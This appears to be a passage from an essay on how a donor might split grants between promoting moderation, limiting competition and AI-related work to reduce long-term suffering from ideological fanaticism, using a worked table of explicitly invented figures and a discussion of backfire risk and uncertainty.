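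A single grant also buys very little. A 2014 estimate from the Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that hiring someone to promote cooperation costs $150,000 a year, and that 10 billion person-years of this work would have a 10 percent chance of turning a race between nations into a compromise. That is the equivalent of about one in every hundred working adults doing it for two centuries. On those figures, a $1 million grant has about a 1 in 15 billion chance of producing a compromise. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and a well-placed grant could do far better than average.

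None of the options is as neglected as a donor might hope. In 2013, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered nuclear nonproliferation underfunded even compared with charities that fight poverty, but suspected that technical AI safety research was better value. The Center for Reducing Suffering wrote in an overview that it knew of no systematic review of whether political reform is a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. Such a review could be worth funding.

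Max Daniel, whom Baumann quotes, says the work of spreading values is crowded because many religious, political and philosophical groups already compete for attention. Baumann replies that most of them appeal to different people. This reply seems more convincing for unusual causes, such as concern for digital minds, than for tolerance, which churches, schools and governments have promoted for decades.

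Campaigns can also provoke opposition. For example, the Westboro Baptist Church's attacks on gay people may have created more activists for gay rights. Baumann thinks compassionate values are unlikely to provoke a backlash because hardly anyone wants the opposite. A campaign for tolerance is more likely to provoke one, because fanatics do want the opposite, and many other people would turn against the campaign if it seemed to favor one party.

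Limiting competition can backfire if one side exploits the other's restraint. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler as an example, along with Germany's hope that trade would change Russia. Removing export controls on chips would be a cooperative gesture toward China, but it could make the United States lose its lead in AI. In 2013, some people worried that merely discussing an AI arms race might start one. This concern matters less now that American and Chinese leaders hold talks about AI.

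### A worked allocation

Suppose the donor has $1 million and considers four possible values of sT. In the table, the values of sT and their probabilities are invented, and the other figures follow from the formula. "Moderation" cuts the fanatics' starting share from 10 to 5 percent, and "limits" halve competition. "AI work" cuts the starting share from 10 to 5 percent and removes a fifth of any advantage fanatics have, but leaves any disadvantage unchanged. These effects of AI work are also invented.

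| sT (invented) | Probability (invented) | Final share if nobody acts | Points saved by moderation | Points saved by limits | Points saved by AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 25% | 0.07% | 0.04 | −0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 35% | 10% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 45.1% | 17.1 | 21.9 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 20% | 94.3% | 5.6 | 36.8 | 20.1 |
| Weighted average | | 31.4% | 6.3 | 11.5 | 10.7 |

If all three were certain to succeed, limits would be the best choice and moderation the worst. To account for backfire, suppose all three grants are equally likely to have an effect, and backfiring does as much harm as succeeding does good. For limits, the donor could borrow a guess from the Center on Long-Term Risk estimate, which gives efforts to promote cooperation a 65 percent chance of helping and a 35 percent chance of hindering. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 30 percent of the benefit. If moderation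 has an 80 percent chance of helping and AI work has a 75 percent chance (both figures are invented), the same calculation leaves 60 and 50 percent.

After these discounts, moderation scores 3.8, limits 3.5 and AI work 5.3. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the donor should give everything to AI work, but the best projects in each area soon run out. Suppose, as another invented figure, that four times as much money in an area achieves only twice as much. The donor should then divide the money in proportion to the squares of the scores, giving about $520,000 to AI work, $260,000 to moderation and $220,000 to limits.

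The ranking is sensitive to these guesses. If the probability of an sT of 5 rises from 20 to 30 percent and the probability of an sT of 0 falls to 25 percent, limits overtake moderation, getting about 29 percent of the money to moderation's 20 percent. If AI work is only half as likely as the others to have any effect, its share falls from 52 to 21 percent, and moderation gets the most. In all these cases, though, each option gets at least a fifth of the money.

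The table leaves out how the strategies help each other. For instance, moderation should score higher if it would make a treaty more likely. Some grants could also serve more than one purpose. Baumann suggests combining advocacy with work on technology by shaping the values of the people who build it. A program for AI researchers from rival countries might promote tolerance while creating contacts that negotiators could use later.

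### Whether such weak numbers can guide a decision

The Center on Long-Term Risk estimate shows how sensitive a calculation like this can be to guesswork. It is the product of more than a dozen guesses, and it puts the suffering prevented by a year of work on cooperation at 60,000 expected years. One guess is a 1 in 10 billion chance that people today are really in a position to influence such a vast future. Changing it to 1 in 100,000 raises the answer to 6 billion years. A skeptic could say that a calculation this sensitive is useless, and the estimate comes with a warning that such calculations are not the best way to compare projects.

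However, comparisons between options are less sensitive to assumptions than estimates of their total value. The size of the future affects every option in much the same way, so it doesn't change which is best. The chance that a grant has any effect also cancels out, unless it differs between options. The choice depends mainly on the sign and size of sT, the risk of backfire, and the relative chances of success, so a donor who can't estimate these well at least knows what to investigate.

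The same invented numbers give a rough estimate of how much that investigation would help. If the donor had to choose between moderation and limits, with no diminishing returns, learning the true value of sT first would increase the expected benefit by about 40 percent. If AI work were a third option, the increase would be only 7 percent, because AI work does fairly well at every value of sT in the table. Nobody can learn sT exactly, but studying which ideologies gain ground in simulated societies of AI systems might hint at its sign.

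When the numbers are this unreliable, it also makes sense to prefer actions that would be good in many futures. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this the strongest reason to promote cooperation, since peaceful institutions would help later generations deal with problems that nobody can foresee today. Courts that can restrain a ruler would also be useful in many futures, but a permanent world authority would not.

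### Power and suffering

The fanatics' share of power is also a poor measure of suffering, because it leaves out suffering that other people cause for the sake of efficiency. Limiting competition might reduce that suffering.

That could make limits worthwhile even when competition works against fanatics. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone else causes one unit of suffering per unit of power, and that halving competition cuts this to half a unit because they no longer have to be so efficient. At an sT of −5, halving competition raises the fanatics' share from 0.07 to 0.9 percent. Total suffering still falls unless fanatics cause more than about 61 units of suffering per unit of power. A regime that spent its resources on torture could easily exceed that, but one that censored books and impoverished its people might not.

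A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts that fanaticism is the right target, because eliminating it could prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The Mongols tolerated other religions and didn't need to think their enemies evil to slaughter them. The commenter thinks they could do it because they were so much stronger, and that spreading power widely is better than relying on benevolence because any powerful group's values may drift.

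The reply is that a conqueror who only wants an empire has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and would probably be willing to bargain, and that the period of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was unusually peaceful. This is a good answer for suffering that somebody wants, but a weaker one for suffering as a by-product, because an empire without any hatred could still run on the labor of minds in pain. Spreading power also has a drawback, since many independent powers may be forced to compete, and a few of them may be fanatical.

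A more direct approach would be to limit what anyone may do with power. Althaus and colleagues think the most important rule in any future constitution for space might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Such a ban would reduce the harm fanatics could do, and nobody would have to defeat or convert them. It would need broader wording to cover suffering that people cause for the sake of efficiency. Its supporters would also have to get it adopted while they were still strong enough to enforce it.
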